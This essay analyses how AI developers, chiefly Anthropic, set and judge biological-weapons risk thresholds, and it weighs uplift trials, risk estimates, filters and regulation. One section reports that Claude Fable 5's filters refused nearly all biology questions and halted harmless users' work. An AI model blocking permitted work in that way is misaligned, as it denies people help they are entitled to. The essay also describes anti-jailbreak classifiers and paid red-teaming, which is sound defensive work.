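Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had met that burden, although it did somewhat better than earlier models on tasks that stood in for weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Sonnet 3.7 that its next most advanced model would have level 3 protections even if nobody had determined that it needed them. Anthropic wanted to have the protections ready before they were required, and to start finding and fixing their faults.

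Tests of Opus 4 then gave further grounds for caution. The model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, including ones about acquiring a virus, and specialists who questioned it found its behaviour more concerning. Some outside testers said it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model tested at the same time, improved more modestly and did not come near the threshold, so Anthropic did not give it the new protections.

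These results show that Opus 4 was better than its predecessor, but not how far it was from the threshold. Anthropic said that "clearly ruling out" the risks was not possible, that it was still evaluating the model, and that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. It did rule out the need for level 4, as its policy required.

Anthropic chose the safeguards before it had the results and would probably have applied them even if the scores had been lower, so the decision to apply them is weak evidence about the model. The level 3 label was a precaution and does not prove that Opus 4 could help make a weapon.

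The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block the harmful ones. To train them, Anthropic described which uses to forbid, which to allow, and which to allow even though they were close to harmful ones, then generated artificial examples of each. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards on many questions. The experts it consulted thought an attacker would need repeated help over a long period, so Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up.

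Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks, monitored conversations after they took place, and exempted some vetted organisations from parts of the filtering. It used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. One limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that a thief copying a file as large as the model would probably be noticed before finishing.

Anthropic said it "may remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the level 3 threshold. It gave no deadline in the announcement and did not say what result would be enough. In September 2026, in a statement quoted by the radio station WDBO, it said that Opus 4 had been "well below" the level at which the model could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. But the level 3 threshold concerned people with basic training, so the statement does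 not settle whether Opus 4 had passed it.

OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent two months later, but it treated the model as High, whereas Anthropic had left the status of Opus 4 undetermined. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that year's report, describes a wider pattern in which major developers released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

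A provisional rating can last a long time. OpenAI was still calling its biological rating precautionary in September 2026, for a much stronger model. Once the safeguards are in place, a developer has little reason to pay for a trial that might show whether the model is dangerous. If the trial finds no danger, the developer could remove safeguards it has already built, but it would have to publicly defend that decision.

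### What the developers' tests measure

Ho and Berg asked whether the published tests justified Anthropic's decision. They examined eight developers and found that four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about biological tests. Anthropic had reported ten such tests for Opus 4, and OpenAI had reported four for its models o3 and o4-mini. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

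Of the three most common question sets, two were already largely saturated by June 2025. In one, models had to find errors that the question writers had put into published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct version. Another set consisted mostly of questions that reminded them of a science quiz. They rated the Virology Capabilities Test more highly because it asks about practical problems in virus experiments that the internet does not answer. According to Anthropic, Claude went from below the level of leading experts on that test to comfortably above it within a year. Ho and Berg accepted that this made the danger more credible, but they still doubted that one could infer real uplift from multiple-choice questions.

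Anthropic's own planning trials resembled the danger more closely because people took part in them. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of necessary steps. People with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer mistakes that would have caused the plans to fail. Anthropic contrasted this with a similar experiment in 2023 that had found no significant difference, and took the change as a warning sign.

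The trial could show that Opus 4 improved plans, but its threshold for danger is hard to interpret. Anthropic had said that a fivefold uplift would indicate "significant additional risk". The group with only the internet scored 25%, so a fivefold uplift would have required a score of 125%. If 100% was the maximum, even perfect plans would have given only a fourfold uplift. No model could then have reached the threshold, and the test would have been impotent, in Kipping and Wright's terms. Ho and Berg allow that the scale may have gone above 100%, but Anthropic had not published its range.

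Anthropic had also run a laboratory study in 2024. Eight people followed basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and the company saw no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might matter less than many people think. It said the study was very small and gave no strong evidence about uplift either way.

A calculation supports that caution. If each group had four people, the result would have been statistically significant only if everyone with Claude succeeded and nobody without it did. That was not possible, since the people without Claude did well. The hint about tacit knowledge is slightly better evidence because it does not depend on comparing the groups, but it applies only to basic procedures.

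Ho and Berg added that the tests missed the two obstacles that sceptics consider most important, manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. They also thought outsiders had to take most of the results on trust. Developers have good reason to hide details that could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubted that this explained every omission, since disclosing a score's maximum value is hardly dangerous. Developers also have a reason to test lightly, because finding a danger would mean extra work and restrictions.

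They nevertheless judged Anthropic's precaution "largely justified". The tests did not provide strong evidence that a model could help an amateur make a weapon, mostly because they could show so little, but what they did show made the danger plausible. The argument is a sound defence of inexpensive safeguards but would be a poor defence of expensive ones, because the less a developer's tests can reveal, the more easily it can say that it cannot rule something out.

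### From beginners to expert teams

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, explains that the new version puts less emphasis on thresholds that a test either rules in or rules out, and more on overall risk assessments, which Anthropic publishes in regular Risk Reports. In discussing the change, Anthropic acknowledged that tests may not clearly separate safe models from dangerous ones, and that a developer may spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity". This zone corresponds to the band between 1 − *s* and *s*, where the evidence excludes neither the danger nor its absence.

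The company now distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological danger. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, another unofficial summary, gives the definition that applied to Mythos Preview. A model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert members, to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

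Anthropic's wording on CB-1 became firmer between July and September 2026. In July it wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which is a decision about safeguards. By September it was making a claim about the model itself, writing that it "judged" Claude Mythos 5.1 to have them. Because these are different models, the change does not show that Anthropic reconsidered the same evidence. The judgment still depends on proxies, because nobody has published a laboratory trial showing that any of these models helps beginners complete the work.

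CB-2 has become harder to judge than CB-1. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed several automated evaluations for CB-1 but only one for CB-2, alongside questioning by experts and trials with people. It concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2, partly because the model was bad at judging how complicated an experiment should be. In June 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 in that model's *System Card* (2026), but it accepted that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, and it added protections against novel weapons anyway.

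Those two statements are hard to reconcile under a definition based on whether a model can "significantly help". They are consistent only if significant help with part of the work does not count as significant help in producing a weapon worse than COVID-19.

Anthropic changed the definition two months later, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the updated threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The article also reports that Anthropic believes its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

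There is a reasonable case for the change. "Significantly help" is vague, because an excellent search engine might significantly help a team of experts. In September, Anthropic described rare expert talent as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. If that is right, a threshold based on replacing such talent measures the most important step.

The new wording also makes the threshold harder to reach, because a model could halve the time a team needs, or double its chance of success, without replacing any of its members. Anthropic also revised the threshold when its models were already close to the old one. As with the margin in an equivalence test, even a sensible choice is less reassuring when it is made after seeing the data. An outside review would help. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can now demand one but has not.

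The revision did not immediately weaken the safeguards on Anthropic's most capable public model, Claude Fable 5.1 (the public version of Mythos 5.1), which the company released with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited Anthropic with revealing much information it could have withheld.

The burden of proof has also changed, though less visibly. In May 2025, uncertainty about whether a model had reached a threshold was enough to require stronger safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the CB-2 threshold, though it held this judgment "with some uncertainty". Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has reached a threshold. A developer that must be 95% confident it has not would have to act as if it had, while a developer that reports the more likely answer would say the model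 is below the threshold. Anthropic still applied safeguards against novel weapons, but at its own discretion, so users and governments have less assurance that it will do the same next time.

### What result would have counted

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks, and an older model answers instead. Help Net Security reports that in early testing these filters blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version's, though Anthropic says they are as robust as before.

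To assess CB-2, Anthropic had teams of experts use Mythos 5.2 on two demanding scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth metals. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. In the first scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, as did 14 of the 16 in the second.

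Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that the model made the work about seven times faster. But that figure rests on an estimate, and the participants' statements are opinions. In the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, even though the group with AI completed the core tasks no more often. Measuring the speed-up properly would require similar teams working without the model.

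No report produced with any model had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and treating small variations on existing work as new. It concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but bad at recognising what was new or which technical details mattered.

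Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but he complained that nobody outside the company knew what would have counted as crossing it. He asked "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". He also doubted that the method would detect a dangerous model in advance, because each new model does slightly better than the last and no single increase looks decisive.

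The feasibility score would be an obvious candidate for a threshold announced in advance. If Anthropic had announced that an average of 6 would count as crossing the threshold, a highest score of 3 would have been a clear pass, and a later rise to 5 would have shown everybody that the next model might fail.

Developers have some reason not to publish exact criteria, which might show attackers which abilities matter most. A single numerical threshold can also be wrong, as the fivefold threshold for Opus 4 probably was, and experts who read a whole report may notice a danger that a score does not reflect. Anthropic could address most of these concerns by giving its criteria privately to outside evaluators before the tests begin. Suitable evaluators already exist, since the UK AI Security Institute and METR both tested Mythos 5.2 before its release.

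### When one missing step is enough for "not crossed"

A deeper objection concerns how the threshold is defined. CB-2 describes a finished result, a team that uses a model to develop a novel weapon. Showing that a model has crossed it would require evidence on nearly every step of that development, which nobody can ethically collect, whereas a developer can conclude that the model has not crossed it by pointing to a single step that is missing or uncertain. The developer can then treat every worrying result on a proxy as suggestive but insufficient, and so lean towards "not crossed" even while reasoning in good faith throughout.

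The objection is strongest when the step is only uncertain. A developer that says "nobody has shown that the model can help with this step, so it is below the threshold" is arguing from ignorance. But if the evidence shows that the step stops almost every attacker, the developer is correct to conclude that the threshold has not been crossed.

Part of the evidence for Mythos 5.2 is of the better kind, because Anthropic observed the model's failures of judgment rather than assuming them. How much these failures matter depends on the definition, so the August revision changed what the November results meant. Under the old wording, "significantly help", the failures were a weak reason for saying that the model fell short, because a team that includes experts can supply much of the judgment the model lacks. They are a strong reason under the new wording, since a model with poor judgment cannot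 replace a rare expert.

The objection would be even more serious if safeguards depended entirely on the threshold, but Mythos 5 shows that they have not. Still, a threshold is useful mainly because it commits a developer to act when acting is inconvenient. If the developer protects a model it considers below the threshold, it is not doing so because of that commitment.

### Warning levels below the threshold

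One proposed remedy would keep CB-1 and CB-2 as limits and add warning levels between them. Each level would depend on a measurement, such as how much time a model saves a team or how often people have to correct it. The developer would announce in advance which results trigger which safeguards. Partial evidence would then count in favour of action, and a developer that did not want to act would have to explain why.

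The published figures allow a rough test of the idea. If Anthropic had set a warning level at ten working days saved, Opus 5.5 would have fallen below it at 8.4 days and Mythos 5.2 would have exceeded it at 15. (Subtracting the two days the teams spent gives 6.4 and 13, with the same outcome.) The company would then have had to strengthen some safeguard in November. Outsiders could have checked whether it did, which is an advantage over a judgment whose criteria only the company knows.

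The same example shows the main weakness, which is that the developer chooses both the measure and the level. Ten days is an arbitrary number, and a model that produces infeasible plans quickly may be no more dangerous than one that produces them slowly. A level based on feasibility would not have been triggered if Anthropic had set it at 4. The choice of measure would have decided the outcome, so a developer that wanted to avoid a trigger could choose a measure on which it expected little progress.

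Thresholds would be better derived from the harm they are meant to prevent. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to do this. For each type of attack, it multiplies the expected number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm a successful attempt would do. The harm from AI is the total with AI minus the total without it, adjusted for how widely the developer releases the model. A common limit on that figure would let outsiders compare developers, whose thresholds now differ so much that each can claim to meet similar commitments.

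They could produce illustrative figures for computer attacks, which are frequent enough to provide data, though many of their inputs were still their own assumptions. They concluded that the evidence on biological attacks was too thin to support any number. Large biological attacks are so rare that nobody has a reliable estimate of how many are attempted, how often they succeed, or how AI affects either.

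Any biological warning level would therefore be a convention for now, like a speed limit. A convention can still be useful, because drivers know what a limit of 30 miles an hour requires even though nothing special happens at that speed. Safeguards at the lower levels should impose little burden, because some alarms will be false. An outside audit or closer monitoring of vetted users would be easier to justify on such evidence than withdrawing a model from biologists. Developers would also need to replace the levels regularly, because tests of partial abilities saturate too.

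### What Anthropic told investors

In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the company as saying that people can misuse AI "to conduct cyberattacks or to design biological weapons". According to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*, Anthropic also told investors that people could use its own models to help develop such weapons, and that its safeguards could be bypassed or "fail to operate as intended".

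The filing is compatible with the system cards, although it sounds more alarming. "Design" suggests a new weapon, which is the subject of CB-2, and Anthropic had said in September that its model fell short of that threshold. But a model below CB-2 can still give a weapon designer some help. Investors can sue a company that fails to disclose an important risk, so its lawyers include dangers that are merely possible, whereas in a system card Anthropic has to say which side of a threshold a model is on. The filing is therefore not evidence that the company had found a danger it left out of its system cards.

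Readers disagreed about the tone of Anthropic's S-1 filing. Hindustan Times called it one of the wildest filings of the decade, whereas Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

An update to the filing the day after the release of Mythos 5.2 concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this, a doubling of the pace of progress. The company had said in the system card that it believed using the model internally did not double the pace. Mowshowitz objected that the evidence could not support this. One estimate he quotes put the speed-up at 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The interval includes 2, so the estimate rules out neither a doubling nor a smaller speed-up.

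Anthropic then told investors that it had met this threshold after all. For the rule to apply, the company need only "observe or expect" the acceleration, and Anthropic said it based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Mowshowitz thought current models had also reached the threshold, but under this wording Anthropic did not have to settle that before acting.

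The definition of CB-2 refers to what a model can do and doesn't mention what the developer expects. If it were worded like the rule on AI research, Anthropic would have had to ask in November whether it expected one of its next models to replace a rare expert. Mythos 5.2's failures of judgment would then have mattered less, and the rise from 8.4 to 15 working days more.

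## What to do about a biological danger that is not excluded

A developer's threshold sets the point at which the company should add safeguards, but it does not measure how likely an attack is or how much prevention is worth. The formula for when a precaution is worth its cost requires the probability of an attack and the loss it would cause. Anterola and colleagues gave no figures for biological attacks, but Luca Righetti, one of the leaders of the Active Site trial, had already published estimates in 2025, partly so that people could examine and debate the assumptions behind them.

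### From a trial result to a yearly risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers a single scenario, in which one person or a group of up to five makes a known virus without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, releases it, and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It leaves out states and larger groups, so the total risk from biological misuse would be higher.

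Righetti multiplies six numbers. The first four depend on the kind of person.

| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with this education and enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Share of those who would also succeed outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
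| People per million of these who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Success outside the laboratory includes getting materials and avoiding the police. Righetti's tables label this row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his calculation uses it as a success rate. The last two inputs are the chance that a release starts an epidemic (about 20%) and the number of deaths if it does (about 2.5 million).

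Some of these inputs come from good data, such as education statistics for the rough number of people with science degrees and past pandemics for how deadly epidemics tend to be. The number who would try is mostly a judgment. Estimates per million science graduates a year were about 0.01 based on known attempts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and about 0.1 based on plots to assassinate US presidents. Surveyed experts and forecasters gave answers from under 0.01 to 100, though Righetti suspected that some had misread the question. He chose 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. Public records may also miss most cases. For one poison, they show about one incident in the United States every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

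With these inputs, Righetti estimated a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year, or about one every 670 years. His 90% range was 0.02% to 1.4%.

He then supposed that AI had passed two tests. In a three-month laboratory trial, it had raised the share of science graduates who could make a virus by ten percentage points, from 1% to 11%. It had also helped them write attack plans that national security judges scored at 7 out of 9, while teams with only the internet had scored 3.5 in 2023. He estimated that without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise to 1.05%, with a range from 0.15% to 12.75%. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which he valued at roughly $100 billion.

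Righetti obtained these results from simulations that drew each input from a range. Multiplying his central values gives slightly different totals but shows where the increase comes from.

| Inputs changed, each added to the ones above | Chance of an epidemic per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| Science graduates succeed in the laboratory 11% of the time | 0.47% |
| PhDs and other people also do better in the laboratory | 0.69% |
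| Twice as many people without a PhD try | 1.14% |

The laboratory trial would measure only the first of these changes. Righetti assumed the others, because a model that helps graduates would probably help other people too, and more people might try if they expected to succeed. Without the last assumption, the increase would be little more than half as large.

The Active Site trial made a rise of ten points in beginners' success unlikely for mid-2025 models, at least on its own easier tasks, but it could not exclude a doubling. By the same calculation, if AI doubled the laboratory success of everyone without a PhD, the yearly risk would rise only from 0.16% to 0.20%, whereas doubling the success of PhDs instead would raise it to 0.28%. On Righetti's figures, PhDs account for about three-quarters of the present risk, because they are much more likely to succeed and, in his judgment, to try.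 A trial of beginners may therefore miss the people in whom a moderate improvement would raise the risk most.

An attacker could keep trying for longer than the trial's eight weeks, but Righetti expects most would give up fairly soon. He estimates that of those who put in a month of effort, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year.

### How far the experts agreed

Six experts and five forecasters with strong records read a draft of Righetti's report and then estimated the yearly chance of an epidemic themselves. Their median was 0.1% without the AI advances and 0.6% with them, somewhat below his figures. Because the reviewers had already read his numbers and reasoning, their agreement supports his figures less than independent estimates would.

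Individual reviewers disagreed much more than the medians suggest. For several inputs, one person's 90% range lay entirely outside another's. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve the technical problems for someone acting alone, while another expected a stronger effect than most people did. Their uncertainty also grew with each stage of the calculation. The typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for the number of deaths.

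The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* is a larger survey about a broader danger. In it, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. This test consists of the questions about practical problems that Ho and Berg had rated highly.

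Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The experts' estimate of the risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, because someone who expects a result in 2031 and is told to imagine it in 2026 will also imagine that AI is improving much faster in general. Part of the increase may reflect that wider change and not the danger from a model that can pass this one test.

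Later forecasts support this caution. Before the results of the Active Site trial, Parry and colleagues asked a different group a similar question. The median answer was again 0.3%, although AI had met the condition months earlier. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The median rose only to 0.7% when the group was asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it.

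In the original survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular live virus, less than the 1.5% for a good score on a test. Making the virus is much closer to the harm, so the first figure should probably be higher than the second. People find it hard to give consistent answers about such small probabilities, and a difference of a quarter of a percentage point means little here.

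The forecasts are more useful for comparing safeguards. The experts thought the 1.25% would fall to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and kept them closed, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. They expected these measures together to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

### What a safeguard is worth

Suppose a government is considering whether to require filters like Anthropic's on the most capable models. Righetti estimates that AI would add $100 billion a year in losses if it passed his two tests. Suppose, for illustration, that the filters would prevent half of this loss and cost $1 billion a year in computing and lost research. Under the formula for a worthwhile precaution, the filters are worthwhile if the chance that the models already pass both tests is above 1 / (0.5 × 100), or 2%.

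| Change to one input | Added loss per year | Filters worthwhile if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | 2% |
| A release is half as likely to start an epidemic | $50 billion | 4% |
| A release is twice as likely to start an epidemic | $200 billion | 1% |
| A tenth as many people try | $10 billion | 20% |
| Ten times as many people try | $1,000 billion | 0.2% |
| Filters prevent only 5% of the harm | $100 billion | 20% |

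The number of people who would try has the largest effect on the threshold. Across Righetti's range for that number, the threshold varies from 0.2% to 20%, so two officials who agree about everything a laboratory could measure might still reach opposite decisions. His range for the number of deaths is just as wide, but it mainly reflects differences between epidemics, and the calculation uses only the average. In most of the historical estimates he compares, that average is between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths.

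The last row matters because an attacker blocked by a filter on one model may use another. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to assume that all the leading models were closed. If equally good models are available without filters, one company's filters may prevent very little and still cost nearly as much.

The figure of $100 billion is probably too low for this purpose. Righetti's 12,000 deaths is the difference between the medians of two sets of simulations, and a few enormous epidemics pull the means well above the medians. If his results are log-normally distributed, the means are about four times the medians, which would cut every threshold in the table to about a quarter of its listed value. Righetti concluded that AI at this level would justify targeted safeguards and compared them to seat belts, which made cars safer without banning them.

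### What Anthropic's filters cost biologists

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how much a cautious filter can inconvenience people. The model's filters passed almost every biology question to a less capable Claude model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users said harmless requests had stopped their work halfway through a task.

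In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that an update had cut these switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. Fable would now answer far more questions about symptoms, test results and school biology, and give doctors more help. It still handed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic said it was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

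Even if a filter is changed to block 85% fewer questions, most of the people it turns away may be harmless. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 comes from an attacker. A filter that blocks every biology question turns away 99,999 harmless questions for each harmful one. After the 85% reduction, it still turns away about 15,000.

Anthropic loosened the filters without having found the model to be less dangerous. In the same announcement, it said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift". Because misuse could be catastrophic, it had accepted that the first filters would block many harmless questions. Those broad filters also let people in other fields use the model weeks or months earlier than they could have if Anthropic had waited for better ones.

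Anthropic seems to have both improved its filter and decided to tolerate some more risk. It spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate allowed from forbidden requests, and retrained the filter to tell them apart more accurately. But Anthropic also said that it blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin, and the update allowed many requests that had been inside that margin.

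Outsiders would need to know what share of harmful requests the filter missed before and after the update to tell how much each change contributed. Anthropic said only that the new version would "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. If the share of missed requests stayed the same, the update had almost no downside, but if it rose, Anthropic had changed how it weighed misses against false alarms.

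Another way to limit the filter's harm to legitimate research is to find out who is asking. With the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced an access programme for biology that the company had developed with the US government. A vaccine researcher can show who she is, so Anthropic does not have to infer her purpose from her question. This puts a burden of proof on the researcher, which will be easier to meet at a large university than at a small company or in a country where Anthropic does not offer its models.

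### Whether restrictions should wait for evidence

Governments face a similar choice, but their rules bind everyone and can take years to change. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should follow the best available evidence and concentrate on marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. If AI adds no risk, a restriction burdens people without preventing any harm.

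Expert opinion alone would not meet this standard. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will increase it within two to three years. This figure combines a claim about the present with a forecast, and it does not show how large the increase is.

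*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent people from collecting it. Developers control access to their models and much of the information about them, and they have little reason to pay for studies that could lead to restrictions. The paper points out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation by calling for more research. It therefore recommends that the first rules produce evidence, for example by requiring developers to document their models, assess risks and let outsiders test them.

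The research on AI and biology gives this reply some support. Peppin and colleagues described the existing studies as "nascent, often speculative in nature", and Ho and Berg found that half of the developers they examined had apparently published no biological tests. But the AI industry voluntarily helped pay for the Active Site trial, and the trial's result was mildly reassuring.

Bommasani and colleagues, like Casper and colleagues, want governments to make developers more transparent and to protect independent researchers who test models. The two groups disagree mainly about what to do by default while the evidence is coming in. Bommasani and colleagues would normally hold off on a costly restriction until someone has shown that AI adds to the danger. Casper and colleagues think this makes it too easy to neglect dangers that are new or hard to measure.

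The *International AI Safety Report* calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on weak evidence, their measures may turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, the danger may arrive before they are ready. One partial solution is to agree in advance which findings will trigger which measures, as with the warning levels for developers. Governments can also pay for better evidence. A laboratory trial with 440 people per group, enough to detect a doubling of beginners' success, would cost about $11 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, or about 1% of the yearly cost assumed for the filters above.

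Rules that require evidence are also far less burdensome than rules that restrict what a model may do, so a much lower probability of harm is enough to justify them.

### Models that nobody can recall

Waiting is riskier when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy the model, run it on their own computers and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse, and the developer cannot recall the copies. By contrast, if Anthropic finds that it loosened Fable's filters too far, it can tighten them the same day.

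Suppose an open model would remain useful to attackers for five years, until better defences or other changes made it irrelevant. Releasing it by mistake would add five years of risk, while delaying it for a year of tests would lose only one year of its benefits. If the other figures stay the same, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.4%. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence before an open release than before a closed one, even when the two models are equally capable.

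Supporters of open models point out that these models let scientists inspect how they work, keep private data on their own computers and continue their research if a company withdraws its product. Releasing another open model may also add almost no risk if attackers can already download one that is just as good. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made this marginal risk central to the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, and found that earlier studies had not measured it well enough.

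The weakness of this reply is that the comparison changes with every release. If each new open model is only slightly more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, even though the models together add a great deal. A regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as what people could do with the internet alone. That would show how much the danger had grown, but it would still be unfair to blame the latest developer for the whole increase.

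Developers can also try to make an open model safer before they release it. Righetti lists removing dangerous material from the training data as one possible safeguard. This should be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because the model never learned the material. An attacker might still supply the missing information later, so a developer would need to test for that before publishing the weights.

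### Who has to produce the evidence by law

The European Union puts much of the burden on developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer that disagrees must give substantiated reasons why its model is an exception. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, even if they publish the weights.

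The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these mandatory duties. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risk that their models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must set an acceptable level of risk in advance, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and not go ahead if the risk is above that level.

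California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires less. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, and they must report serious safety incidents to the state. They do not have to convince a regulator that the model is safe before releasing it.

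In legal terms, SB 53 imposes a burden of production but no burden of persuasion. The EU code comes closer to imposing both, since a signatory has to conclude that the risk is acceptable. But the signatory chooses what level of risk it will accept, so the standard of proof still depends largely on the company. Neither would have settled in advance what result should count as crossing Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, though both make it easier to ask that question.

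In the United States, developers have mostly consulted the federal government about such risks voluntarily. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the government to review new models and set safety standards. According to Hindustan Times, several heads of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to require companies that supply synthetic DNA to screen every order and keep records. No such law has passed. Screening would work whichever model an attacker had used, including an open one, but AI companies have an obvious interest in safeguards that other businesses would have to operate.

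### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In autumn 2026 the United Kingdom announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times describes as the first of its kind. The lab is meant to use AI to speed up research into diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to make sure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work with the lab and plans to give the lab access to its models.

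The lab still has to turn the second purpose into questions that an experiment can answer. It could measure how much current models help beginners and trained biologists with harmless laboratory tasks, and test whether filters and DNA screening stop people who try to get around them. It could repeat these trials as new models appear.

Companies may supply up to two-thirds of the money, and the results could affect what they are allowed to sell. The lab's findings will therefore be more convincing if it announces its criteria before each study and the companies cannot choose the tests or delay publication.

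Experiments can measure how many volunteers succeed, but even excellent ones can't measure how many people in the world want to cause an epidemic, which is the most important input to the cost comparison. Righetti expects that number to remain especially hard to estimate, though he thinks government agencies with access to private information may be able to narrow it down.
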